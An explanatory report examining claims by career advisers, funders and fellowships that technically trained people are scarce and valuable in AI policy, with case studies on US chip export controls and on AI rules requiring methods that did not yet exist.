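# The case for technically trained people in AI policy: what career advisers and funders claimed, and what their placements showed

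## Who gives the advice, who pays, and what "technical" means

AI policy, also called AI governance, covers how governments, companies and international bodies make and carry out rules and decisions about artificial intelligence. The work includes drafting bills, briefing officials, testing AI models, writing export rules for computer chips and setting security standards for AI developers. Since 2017, a fairly small group of career advisers, philanthropic funders and training programmes has urged people with backgrounds in machine learning, computer hardware, information security and related sciences to take up this work. They argue that such people are scarce in policy and unusually useful there. Much of the effort has focused on Washington, where the largest programmes place their recruits.

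Five organisations matter most to this report. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that began in Oxford in 2011, gives free career advice to people who want to do good with their working lives. It publishes career reviews, runs a job board and talks to readers one to one. *Technical governance*, its review of technical work in AI policy, is written for people with quantitative backgrounds, including those who had never considered policy.

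Coefficient Giving is a philanthropic funder that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its founding partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. When it announced the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said that the couple had given over $4 billion with its help and that it had begun supporting AI safety work in 2015.

The other three run policy fellowships, which select people, train them and usually pay them to work for a fixed term in a government office or think tank. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society, runs the oldest, which sent seven scientists to congressional offices in 1973. According to AAAS's *Program History*, the 2024–25 class had 281 fellows, and the programme now places people in federal agencies and the judiciary as well as Congress. It covers all of science,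 including AI. TechCongress, which started in late 2015, places technologists only in Congress, in equal numbers with Republicans and Democrats. The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the youngest fellowship, which concentrates on AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies and sends people to Congress, agencies and think tanks.

### Who pays whom

Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, whose *Our donors* list records about £45 million in donations up to January 2026. More than £20 million of that came from Coefficient Giving, and no other donor listed has given more than £2 million. 80,000 Hours also discloses this funding in its career review, in a brief note beside the funder's name.

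Horizon's flagship programme began inside the same funder, Open Philanthropy. Remco Zwetsloot, who later co-founded Horizon, had been hiring staff for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that Open Philanthropy also mainly funded. Zwetsloot kept meeting applicants who knew the technology well but had no policy experience, and found them risky to hire. In an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot described running a trial fellowship incubated by Open Philanthropy, after which launch grants helped set up Horizon as a separate organisation. Open Philanthropy put the cost of the 2022 cohort at $2,869,940, some of it paid to fellows directly and some to their hosts.

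Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that the relationship was hands-off from the start, that Horizon takes no policy positions, and that it turns down money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. Horizon has since found other funders, but outsiders cannot always identify them. The tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show two large grants from 2024, $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both organizations pass on money for donors who need not be named.

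Horizon also funds other fellowships, with grants of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. TechCongress' policy, as stated in *About Us*, is to take no money from technology companies and to cap any one funder at a quarter of its budget. AAAS, by contrast, ran a group of AI fellows in Congress with substantial support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia, according to a critical press report reposted on belfry.rip.

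The recommendations overlap as well. 80,000 Hours sends readers to a career website that Horizon runs, and it praised the AAAS fellowship in an older review. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the page that advertised Horizon's forerunner, referred applicants to 80,000 Hours' articles. The advice may still be right, but someone who hears it from the adviser, the funder and the fellowship has not heard it from three independent sources.

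### How a fellowship works

Applicants to Horizon's 2027 cohort go through the usual sequence of written questions, interviews, references and a short paid work test, according to the call for applicants reproduced in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). TechCongress asks for two essays and a technology policy memo, and its reviewers don't see applicants' names in the first round.

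The programmes then train recruits in how government works, assuming they already know enough about the technology. Horizon's course runs part-time and mostly online from January to March, covers the workings of the federal government, memo writing and policy analysis, and ends with a weekend in Washington. TechCongress spends three full weeks on legislative procedure, committee jurisdiction and oversight letters. TechCongress (2026) reported that Horizon fellows joined its January 2026 recruits for a tour of Capitol Hill and a launch event where both groups could meet congressional staff.

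The recruit next has to find a host office, meaning the congressional office, agency or think tank where they will work, and nearly everyone succeeds. The fellowship makes introductions and coaches recruits for interviews, but the host chooses whom to take. According to TechCongress' *How to host a fellow*, TechCongress emails names and short biographies to congressional offices in both chambers, interested offices interview whomever they like, and an office can make an offer without clearing it with anyone. In Open Philanthropy's original scheme, a finalist became a "fellow" only after securing a host, and anyone who didn't find one within the matching period left the programme.

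In a congressional placement through TechCongress, the host pays nothing. TechCongress covers the whole stipend, and congressional ethics rules forbid the office from adding to it. Early-career fellows in the 2026 term received the equivalent of $73,500 a year and mid-career fellows $96,720, according to TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*. Horizon also pays its fellows directly, and pays more: for 2027 the base salaries are $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. AAAS, by contrast, makes the host office mentor responsible for seeing that a funding mechanism covers the cost before the fellow arrives, according to its *Expectations of Host Office Mentors* (2026). Some congressional fellows who attend the AAAS orientation receive a stipend from a partner society instead. IEEE-USA's *General Information* sets out one engineering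 association's terms for this arrangement.

The host directs the fellow's work, regardless of who pays. According to Horizon's call, the host organisation fully supervises its fellows. AAAS wants the mentor to meet the fellow regularly, ideally every other week, and to help draw up a plan of projects within 45 days. TechCongress does not require supervisors to report back. It encourages offices to give fellows technology issues, but the office and the fellow decide the portfolio together, so a cybersecurity engineer could spend part of the year on unrelated work.

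TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* describes fellows reading legislation, following the news, meeting outside groups and advising staff. Some also help organise hearings or write oversight letters. TechCongress acknowledges that a fellow rarely gets a bill passed, and it judges success more by what fellows learn than by what they produce. That is a sensible standard for a training scheme, but it is little help in judging whether policy got better.

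Terms last about a year, or six months for Horizon's junior fellows, and Horizon allows a second term. When the funding ends, the fellow needs a job, which may be with the host, elsewhere in government, at a think tank or back in industry. TechCongress offers sessions with a career coach towards the end of the fellowship. It also declines to send an office fellows in consecutive years, because under ethics rules a fellow should not replace a full-time employee. An office that has come to rely on its engineer therefore has to pay the salary for one itself. Zwetsloot similarly told the Chronicle that fellowships are too small to be a long-term solution and that government needs the expertise permanently on its own staff.

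### What counts as technical

People in this debate use "technical" for at least four kinds of background, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

The least demanding meaning of "technical" is a degree in computing, or a few courses and some serious self-study. 80,000 Hours uses the word at this level when it tells readers that a bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in machine learning is often highly valued in Washington. Someone with this training could, for example, explain to a senator's staff that a compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies to an AI model. They would need to understand the idea and put it plainly, but they wouldn't need to have trained a large model.

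Working as an engineer also gives people a sense of what is hard to build and what tends to break. TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* includes Rae Moar, a software engineer who built testing infrastructure at Google and led the work that brought agreement on open-source testing standards before joining the minority staff of the House Oversight Committee. If a draft bill required companies to test their systems, someone with that background could judge whether an engineering team could run the test as written.

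Research-level machine learning experience means having designed and run experiments on models. For example, an evaluation might test whether a model could help someone make a weapon. If the model gives no useful help, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have prompted it badly. It takes research judgement to decide which explanation is right and how much weight a regulator should put on the result, and few people could learn that judgement from a course.

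Specialist knowledge of chips, security or biology is separate from skill in machine learning. For example, an export control on advanced chips has to be drafted so that a manufacturer cannot get under the limit by changing one specification, as Nvidia did after the American rules of October 2022. An excellent machine learning researcher may be no help with this, and a chip designer who could help may never have trained a model.

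The fellowships' entry rules do not match any of these levels. AAAS requires a doctorate or a master's in engineering, according to the University of Chicago's summary for its students. But Drexel University's *AAAS Science & Technology Policy Fellowships* includes doctorates in the social and behavioural sciences, so an AAAS fellow can be highly qualified and know no computing. Horizon asks for demonstrated expertise in a technology area, but accepts coursework or deep self-study as proof and has taken historians and lawyers. TechCongress comes closest to requiring engineers, yet it has lately widened its search to people with legal or programme experience in fields such as climate and government modernisation. Zwetsloot's own doctorate is in political science. Counting fellows therefore overstates the number of technically trained people, and overstates the number of machine learning researchers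 even more.

### One slogan, four claims

80,000 Hours sums up the common message when it says that people with quantitative training are so "badly undersupplied" in policy organisations that these organisations often prize even modest credentials. That message contains four claims, and any of them could be true while another is false.

One claim is that few technically trained people work in AI policy. Testing this requires counting the staff in offices that handle AI by their type and level of training. A low number would not show a shortage unless the work needed more people with that training.

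A shortage exists when employers want more qualified people than they can hire on the terms they offer. 80,000 Hours says there is one, with "far more roles open than people qualified to fill them." Posts that stay vacant, searches that fail, or pay that rises to attract candidates would be evidence of a shortage, while a long queue of qualified applicants for each post would be evidence against it. Vacancies can be hard to interpret because 80,000 Hours itself warns that policy work pays much less than industry, and engineers who refuse a job at one salary might take it at another. Success in matching fellows is weaker evidence of a shortage than it may seem, because a congressional office that accepts a free engineer has shown only that it would rather have one than not, and it might be unwilling to give up part of its budget or another member of staff to get one.

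Headcounts and vacancy rates can't settle the claim that technical training improves policy. The ideal test would put people with different training in the same post and compare the results, but this is hard to arrange when each office takes one TechCongress fellow at a time. The next best test is to follow a particular rule or provision through its drafts and ask whether it depended on something the fellow knew, and whether a capable lawyer in the same post could have got the answer by calling an expert. A former fellow's continued employment in government is evidence about careers, but very little evidence that the fellow's training improved policy.

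The last claim is that modest credentials are enough. One could test it by comparing people with a bachelor's degree or some coursework against researchers and specialists in similar posts, or by looking at whom employers hire when they can choose between them. The answer surely depends on the task, since explaining a compute threshold takes far less expertise than drafting a chip control. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a shortage. Universities produce very large numbers of computing graduates, so if an ordinary degree is enough, the pool of qualified people is enormous. Employers would then have to be short of something else: people willing to accept the pay, people who can also handle the politics, or a way for employers and candidates to find each other.

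## The career advisers' case: policies fail on technical detail, and few people can supply it

80,000 Hours now says that employers are short of technical people and that a computing degree is enough. It started with a more careful claim and took about nine years to reach this one.

### From "relatively rare" to "badly undersupplied"

In the 2017 *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, Miles Brundage, then an AI policy researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called a technical background in AI an "important and relatively rare asset in policy work". Brundage added that it needs to be combined with policy expertise, and suggested that researchers who lack that expertise team up with someone who has it.

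The guide set a moderate technical standard for newcomers to AI policy. They should be able to pass for AI researchers in casual conversation at a conference, even if they could not write a new research paper. Brundage suggested reading about three AI papers a week. AI was one of several subjects on the guide's list, along with law, economics, political science, philosophy and national security. Of the specialists in these subjects, Brundage described only those in national security as underrepresented.

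Brundage still thought moving from AI research into policy was especially promising, because one person might affect the field more by shaping a company's or country's decisions than by finishing another technical project. But in 2017 there were few good policy proposals to apply technical knowledge to, and Brundage expected it to be years before implementing long-term AI policy mattered as much as working out what it should be.

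In its 2023 career review, written after ChatGPT had made AI a political subject, 80,000 Hours made the claim about modest credentials in almost the same words as in its current one. It also said that the field needed a mix of technical people, policy people and some who were both, and that many technical people might lack the temperament for policy.

In March 2024, 80,000 Hours argued more urgently in *The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI*, which partly corrected the organisation's earlier advice. It had praised technical safety research (work on making AI systems themselves behave safely) for years, and this had led some readers to think such research was the main path for anyone good with computers. 80,000 Hours now thought these readers were underrating what they could do in policy. As evidence of demand for technical people there, it cited conversations with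 experts working in Washington.

The 2026 review went further than Brundage's remark about rarity and claimed a shortage, using the phrase "badly undersupplied". Neither the review nor the 2024 article gives a figure for vacancies or candidates.

The stronger wording may reflect a real change, however. Between 2017 and 2024, governments held international AI summits, restricted chip exports and passed the EU's AI Act. People in the field were debating safety testing protocols, information security standards and "safety cases", in which a developer must make a structured argument that a model is safe enough to release. Such specific rules give a technical person much more to check than the broad strategic questions of 2017 did. Demand for technical people could easily have outgrown supply even as their number in policy rose.

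### The argument as premises

At its strongest, the case runs as follows.

1. On some important questions, policymakers already agree about what they want.
2. Whether they get it depends on technical details, such as how a rule defines a powerful chip or what a safety test can prove.
3. Too few people in policy can judge those details.
4. Many of the jobs need only modest technical knowledge, so a large number of people could help.

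If all four claims hold, a person with a computing degree who moves into policy can supply the technical detail missing from policies that already have political support, which would be an unusually good use of a career.

Agreement about aims is easiest to find on chips. 80,000 Hours points to the House of Representatives' 369 to 22 vote in January 2026 to stop companies from accessing controlled chips remotely through cloud services. Few subjects in Washington produce a margin like that, so the example is unrepresentative. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) gave industry's open resistance to rules meant to reduce risk as one reason for sending more people into policy. The same newsletter promoted an interview about SB-1047, a controversial AI bill in California. Where companies and legislators disagree about whether to have a rule at all, wording it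 better doesn't settle the disagreement.

The premise about technical detail is much harder to dispute. Fine-tuning, for example, means training a finished model a little further on new data. It costs a small fraction of what the original training did and can remove a model's safety restrictions. A legislator who doesn't know this might require a developer to test a model before publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the model, and assume the results would still apply to the versions people actually use. Someone reading the bill only as a legal text would not notice the mistake.

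Some of the details that make policies fail aren't technical. The cloud loophole arose because American export law covers shipping a chip abroad but not renting out time on one. A good trade lawyer could find that gap without knowing how a chip works. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* gives another example, the opioid laws that Congress passed in 2016 and 2018 with broad public support. They dealt mainly with prescriptions, while illegally made fentanyl drove deaths up until 2022. Congress needed a better forecast of the drug trade, which engineers couldn't have provided.

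The advisers give no headcounts or hiring records to show that technical people are scarce, but they do support their claim that the entry bar is low. They argue that most decision-makers are generalists who need someone to explain, for instance, why model weights are hard to secure. Several experts told 80,000 Hours that acting as a bridge between technical and policy people was among the most useful skills in the career. This argument is persuasive for jobs that consist of explaining, but the advisers' main example is about writing a rule.

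### The chip that fitted under the line

Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips that can each do a great deal of arithmetic and pass results to one another quickly. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, based a rule on both abilities, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).

The communication limit was a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips, according to a law firm's summary, Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022). The arithmetic limit was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. A chip needed a licence for China only if it reached both limits.

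Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That gives it a score of 4,992, and its transfer rate was exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so the rule covered it. Within months Nvidia was selling Chinese customers the A800, which performed as many operations per second but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. Because the rule required both conditions, lowering the transfer rate was enough to exempt the chip.

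A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rule and dropped the transfer rate as a criterion. A chip now fell under the controls if it exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new one for "performance density", as the law firm Hughes Hubbard explains in its summary, *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule Regarding Advanced Computing*. The revised rule therefore covered the A800, which had a performance score of 4,992.

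Performance density is the arithmetic score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The Bureau added it to block another way round the rule, which the law firm Baker McKenzie describes as using a larger number of smaller chips with the same combined power. Suppose a chip scores 5,000 and measures 800 square millimetres. A manufacturer could cut the design in half and sell two chips that score 2,500 each, well under 4,800. But each half would have the same density as the original chip, 6.25 (2,500 divided by 400). The strictest density limit was 5.92, and it applied to any chip scoring at least 1,600.

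So the technical detail decided whether the policy worked, as the advisers say, but it is less clear that the first version failed because nobody involved understood chips.

The timetable gives some support to the advisers' reading. The Bureau released its rule on 7 October 2022 as an "interim final rule", which lets an agency put a rule into force while it asks for comments. The chip limits took effect on 21 October. A week later, the Commerce Department posted *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler 2022), the official briefing for a public call on the new controls. Outside engineers therefore had no formal chance to find the hole before the rule was in force. The Bureau had a respectable reason to work this way, since advance notice of an export ban invites buyers to stock up. But any earlier checking had to happen inside government, where one more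 chip designer could have been valuable.

Judging by the limits they chose, the drafters were reasonably well informed. The A100 sat exactly on one limit and barely above the other, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Somebody had its specifications and knew that the links between chips matter when thousands of them train a model together.

The transfer rate also kept high-end gaming chips outside the rule, because they do a lot of arithmetic but have slow links to other chips, and the rule required both abilities. When the Bureau removed the transfer rate in 2023, it explicitly excluded certain gaming chips, as Baker McKenzie notes. The drafters in 2022 may have knowingly accepted a gap to spare the consumer trade. They may instead have understood the hardware but misjudged how little a slower link would hurt performance, or they may have simply overlooked the gap. The published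 rules are consistent with all three explanations.

The delay is harder for the advisers to explain. Once the A800 was on sale, people could see the problem without special knowledge, yet the fix took until October 2023. Some of that time may have gone into devising the density measure, but removing the transfer-rate condition alone would have caught the A800. If expertise had been the only thing missing, the rule should have changed sooner.

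Nvidia then worked around the better rule by designing the H20 chip to fit within the 2023 limits. Manufacturers can design chips to fall just under any published limit, so expertise can narrow the loophole but not close it.

The example also counts against the claim that modest credentials are enough. To spot the weakness in advance, someone would have had to know how much a large training run slows down when the links between chips lose a third of their speed. The people likely to know this are chip designers and operators of large clusters, who are few and well paid.

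### Rules that assume tools nobody has built

Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) made the best scholarly attempt to show that the problem is general rather than limited to a single chip rule. *Position*, their paper for a leading machine learning conference, argues for more research and more technical staff. They went through policy documents from the EU, the United States and China, picked out requirements that depend on a technical method, and compared each with what researchers could do at the time.

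The European text was the AI Act. The US texts were the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding statement of principles from 2022, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The Chinese texts were rules on recommendation algorithms and on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and other AI-generated content. Reuel and colleagues sorted the requirements into four categories: data, computing power, models, and model outputs.

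The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to pay attention to bias in their training data, but researchers have no generally accepted technical measure of fairness. American and Chinese texts require protection of personal information, but language models could be tricked into revealing personal details from their training data, with no robust defence available.

The gap on computing power is simpler. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model can pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and it requires the developer to notify the European Commission. Reuel and colleagues point out that nobody had a way to verify whether a large model was being trained. A regulator would have to rely on developers to report themselves. Reuel and colleagues mention proposals for chips that count or limit their own computations, but these would need years of engineering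 before any inspector could use them.

European and American rules also required developers to test powerful models for dangerous abilities. Tests did not exist for many of these risks, and experts disagreed about how far to trust the results of those that did. In his order, Biden asked companies to report how they protected model weights from theft, another problem without a dependable solution. Researchers had made good progress on watermarks, hidden signals that mark content as AI-generated, but AI text, images and sound without a watermark remained difficult to detect.

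This paper is better evidence than the chip story because it covers several governments and many kinds of rule, but it is still a collection of examples. Reuel and colleagues did not count the feasible and infeasible requirements, so their paper doesn't show whether such gaps are typical of AI policy or just easy to find. They also left out China's rules on generative AI for lack of space.

These gaps are also hard to use as an argument for placements. If no method exists for detecting a secret training run, a ministry can hire ten machine learning researchers and still not have one. The staff could usefully warn that a requirement is unworkable, but finding a method takes research, much of which will happen in universities and companies. 80,000 Hours' idea of technical governance includes both advising governments and doing this research, so a reader could easily mistake evidence for one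 as evidence for the other.

Reuel and colleagues argue that public bodies need technical staff to set priorities, turn broad aims into verifiable requirements, and enforce those requirements. They concede that there is little empirical evidence on how prepared governments are. Their main figure on supply, that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States went into government, comes from a 2017 source.

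Their most vivid example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand the flight-control software later implicated in two crashes, and the software escaped closer scrutiny because it had been wrongly classed as low-risk. The case shows how much harm a regulator's ignorance can do. But these officials were already engineers who lacked an understanding of one particular system, and hiring more technical graduates would not obviously have given it to them. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that limited resources and industry pressure also played a part.

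They also ask where a regulator's expertise comes from, which the career advice mostly doesn't discuss. AI laws often leave the details to standards bodies, which rely heavily on people from the industry concerned. That does little harm when everyone wants electronic devices to work together, but it is riskier when the standard determines what a company must spend on safety. On this view, a government with plenty of technical advice can still need its own technical people, because it has to judge what the companies tell it.

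President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, ending the reporting duties that Reuel and colleagues had examined. The European Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability directive, which they had used to show how regulators might need to judge technical evidence. But in Europe the duties on the largest general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, so officials there now face the problem of verification in practice.

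Some of the missing tests now exist. Britain's AI Safety Institute, which was new when they wrote and is now called the AI Security Institute, regularly tests leading models, and the United States has a counterpart in the Commerce Department. Working out what the results prove is still difficult, and 80,000 Hours' 2026 review lists it among the details on which policies succeed or fail.

### Policy or safety research

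Many of the people the advisers hope to recruit could do technical safety research instead. 80,000 Hours long ranked that work above policy, but in August 2024 it swapped the two, putting AI governance and policy first among its recommended careers.

One of its reasons was that experts had become keener on technical work within governance. Another was that 80,000 Hours knew of many people with strong technical records who had chosen governance because they expected to make more difference there. Their choices are weak evidence, since 80,000 Hours had been urging such people to consider the move. Other reasons were that jobs were multiplying, governments seemed readier to act than a few years before, and governance was less developed than safety research.

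The most persuasive reasons to value policy were about the limits of research. Much safety research aims to prevent misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its makers did not intend. But a perfectly obedient system could still help a government watch its citizens or a terrorist make a pathogen. If researchers found a way to prevent misalignment, it would protect people only where developers used it, and that might require a law. Policy could also slow development enough to give researchers more time. These are good reasons, but they apply to lawyers and economists as much as to engineers.

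Others in the same circles had already changed their minds. *Even more early career EAs should try AI safety technical research* is a forum post for effective altruists, people who try to work out where their efforts will do the most good. In May 2023 its author added a note withdrawing the conclusion. The author now thought most early-career readers should try governance, except those with exceptional talent for alignment research, because policy had come to look more tractable and alignment research less so.

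The two careers also differ in how hard they are to enter. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* estimates that about 300 people worldwide were working on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI in 2022, and calls the field highly neglected. Yet jobs are difficult to get because too few people can manage new researchers. Google DeepMind's suggested rough test for its research engineers was to reproduce a typical machine learning paper within a few hundred hours. For many policy jobs, by contrast, 80,000 Hours asks that people be able to follow such papers.

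Critics of the advice can reply that a strong researcher gives up more by moving. The value of the move depends on how much better the person would do each job than whoever would otherwise fill it. If a brilliant researcher leaves a safety team and the replacement is much weaker, the team may lose more than a Senate office gains by having that researcher instead of a competent one. The low entry bar strengthens this objection, because if a bachelor's degree is enough to brief a senator, there is little reason for someone with a doctorate to do it.

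The advisers largely accept the point. When 80,000 Hours changed its ranking, it said that safety research was still extremely valuable and would easily be many people's best option if it suited them. *AGI safety career advice*, a guide for people worried about artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work), also recommends choosing mainly by what one is good at and enjoys. 80,000 Hours adds that the line between safety research and policy work is blurred. Someone who designs tests for dangerous abilities may be doing both. A researcher can also move into policy later, bringing technical training and knowledge of the industry that most people in policy lack.

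This reply works well for someone in the middle of the field. Where good applicants compete for few research places, research loses very little when one goes into policy instead, because another will take the place. Research loses much more when someone who could lead a team leaves, because managers are scarce and the juniors that person would have trained may not find another place to train. Advice to "technical people" in general misses this difference, although the advisers' own description of the research job market implies it.

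The objection is much weaker for hardware specialists, because a chip designer who joins the Bureau of Industry and Security probably leaves a semiconductor company, not safety research. 80,000 Hours singles out hardware and information security as areas where deep expertise is unusually valuable to governance. But it also warns that the pay gap with industry widens with seniority, and the engineers who could have foreseen the A800 are likely to be senior.

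## The funders' and fellowships' case: able people exist but cannot get in

80,000 Hours says that policy employers have more openings than qualified people, but the people who run fellowships tend to say nearly the opposite. Travis Moore, the founder of TechCongress, told a House committee that few congressional staff had a technology background, but that this was "not for lack of supply" (*Professionalizing & Enriching the Congressional Internship and Fellowship Experience*, 2021). In the previous year, 865 technologists had applied to TechCongress, some of them willing to give up more than $100,000 in salary. Moore estimated that fewer than twenty of nearly 3,500 legislative staff had training in technology.

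Both claims can be true if "qualified" means more than knowing the technology. An engineer who has never written a policy memo may not be much use to a senator yet, so an office can have plenty of applicants and nobody it is willing to hire. On this view, there are experts who want to work in policy and offices that want to hire experts, but something prevents the hiring. A donor who believes this doesn't have to wait for universities to produce more computer scientists, because some training, introductions and a year's salary should be enough to place the existing ones.

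This diagnosis predates the current interest in AI. In 2013 the Ford and MacArthur foundations supported *A Future of Failure?*, which found that too few technologists were reaching government and non-profits. Freedman Consulting, which produced that report, then interviewed 60 people for *A Pivotal Moment* (2016). Staff from Ford, MacArthur and six other foundations helped shape the research. *A Pivotal Moment* blamed "inadequate supply, misarticulated demand, and an inefficient marketplace". More graduates would increase the supply, but they wouldn't help an employer that can't describe the technologist it needs or can't find one.

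No one Freedman Consulting interviewed thought the existing routes into public work were adequate. But the interviewees mostly worked in the field and were advising foundations on what to fund, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The firm also used "technologist" for everyone from programmers to the leaders of organisations, so the findings are of little use for judging the position of machine learning researchers in particular.

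Moore got a first internship in Congress through a parent who had worked in the Senate. By Moore's account, many others come in through election campaigns, and the first job may be unpaid or pay $28,000 a year. A mid-career software engineer has no obvious place to apply. Moore therefore asked Congress to create a single job board covering every office and to stop running advertisements that conceal which member is hiring.

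Those reforms would cost very little. If employers and candidates merely failed to hear about each other, a good job board would solve most of the problem and nobody would need a fellowship. The case for spending much more depends on employers having a reason to reject technical applicants they have already found.

### The hire that looked too risky

Remco Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2023 that technical applicants with no policy background had looked "really risky" to hire when he worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2019. He said there were very few programmes to send them to instead.

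Employers have reason to hesitate, because a CV shows fairly well whether someone can build a model, but not whether they can write a page that a busy official will use or work patiently with people who disagree with them. A small office has few posts to risk on finding out. The applicant can't show a record in policy without first getting a policy job. No single employer has much incentive to pay for the training, because the person trained can then leave for another office.

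A fellowship avoids these problems because the programme selects and trains the fellow and usually pays for a trial year. A host that gets a weak fellow loses only the use of a desk and some of a supervisor's time. If the fellow is good, other employers in Washington can see it too. It makes sense for a donor who cares about policy as a whole to pay for the training, because such a donor doesn't mind which office benefits. This is a good argument even if technical people aren't rare.

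But Zwetsloot also told the Chronicle that CSET often found it easier to hire policy people and try to teach them the basics of AI. This gave CSET a sensible way to fill its posts without the engineers.

Zwetsloot considered this a real loss to policy and government. The size of the loss depends on how much better the engineer would have done the job than a policy graduate with some training in AI, and the account includes no such comparison. If the basics are enough for most posts, as the career advisers suggest, a funder could pay for courses for the policy staff already in Washington. If they are not enough, a fellowship may well be worth its price, but it should look for people who know far more than a course could teach. The advisers' claim about modest credentials and the funders' claim about experts who cannot get in therefore support each other less than they appear to.

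Moore's reason for founding TechCongress shows the problem both remedies have to solve. In 2013 Moore was on the staff of Representative Henry Waxman, who had to vote on a bill about sharing cybersecurity information. Moore needed to know what it would mean for a company or an agency to anonymise personal data, found nobody on Capitol Hill who could explain it, and asked a technology company's lobbyist. A policy colleague who had taken a short course could have defined the term. Whether anonymised records can be traced back to the people in them is a harder question, and a lobbyist may have an interest in the answer. Somebody on Capitol Hill who had worked with such data would have helped with that question.

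Zwetsloot's story is one manager's recollection of one employer, and he told it four years later, while running a programme that the story justifies. It is more believable because it includes the substitute, a detail that does not help the programme's case. One of the fellows in the first class went to CSET, which was evidently willing to take the risk once somebody else was bearing most of it.

### What Open Philanthropy said it was paying for

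When Open Philanthropy advertised its Technology Policy Fellowship in 2021, it said that AI and biotechnology could profoundly shape society, that American policy would influence how they developed, and that managing their long-term effects was among its top priorities. It therefore wanted to help people who shared these interests gain experience of policy work and find out whether it suited them. This was a more modest case than claiming a national shortage of experts.

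Open Philanthropy put its evidence that hosts wanted such people in a footnote. It had talked to prospective hosts, and it cited two older programmes. TechCongress had received seven placement offers for each fellow it selected in 2020, and 100 offices were interested in AAAS's 30 congressional fellows in 2019. Most Horizon fellows also receive more than one offer, according to Binghamton University. Hosts clearly want these fellows, at least when someone else pays for them.

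Open Philanthropy did not require technical training. It asked experienced applicants for demonstrated expertise in AI, biosecurity or a related field, which a political scientist who had written about AI might reasonably claim. It preferred applicants with a graduate degree but did not specify the subject. Recent graduates applying for junior posts at think tanks needed only a demonstrated interest. Good writing mattered in every track, and for think tanks Open Philanthropy listed data analysis, along with Chinese and Russian, as a useful extra skill.

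In Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2021), an "ask me anything" session for applicants on a forum for effective altruists, somebody asked how its fellowship programme differed from TechCongress and AAAS. Staff expected a fellow's experience to be much the same, but said they particularly wanted people who shared Open Philanthropy's focus on the long-term implications of a few technologies. They would also look closely at whether someone suited policy work, as the older programmes did.

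The 2021 scheme trained and placed people who cared about the same problems as Open Philanthropy, and technical expertise was one thing that could make them useful, so the scheme was more than a matching service for engineers. Horizon, by contrast, says it does not screen applicants for ideological alignment, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

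The first class cost $2,869,940, or about $191,000 for each of its 15 fellows, including running costs. The argument was about getting experts into government, but according to Open Philanthropy's list of hosts, only five fellows went to Congress or federal agencies. The other ten started less directly, at think tanks and similar organisations.

Much larger sums followed. Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, the Washington Examiner reports, and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation passed on millions more from its own donors. The published reasons for this later funding can be very brief. Tax filings collected by Grantable list only "health" as the purpose of the $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust.

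Open Philanthropy funded similar programmes elsewhere. In April 2023 it gave $5.5 million to the RAND Corporation, a large research institute, to spend as its president, Jason Matheny, saw fit. Matheny, who had founded CSET, used the money to start a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* justifies the grant mainly by confidence in Matheny's earlier work. For Europe, Open Philanthropy's *Training for Good Operating Costs and EU Tech Policy Fellowship* records two grants totalling $461,069, which paid for two rounds of a seven-month fellowship and helped with the organiser's running costs. The aim was to help people launch careers focused on emerging technologies.

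In *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, makes a fuller version of the donor's case. It argues that government can't solve the problem alone because government hiring is slow and hard to navigate and scientists earn far less there than in industry. Both complaints are fair. But a fellow who wants to stay in government after the fellowship faces the same slow hiring and low pay, though with a year's experience and some useful contacts.

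Horizon tried to deal with the pay problem by choosing people who would accept lower pay. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that the stipend, then $105,000 for most fellows, should be high enough that money was no reason to turn down the fellowship, but not so high that it attracted people who would never accept a government salary afterwards. This works only if enough good people are willing to take the pay cut. Moore's applicants suggest that some are willing to take it for a year, which doesn't prove that they would take it for ten.

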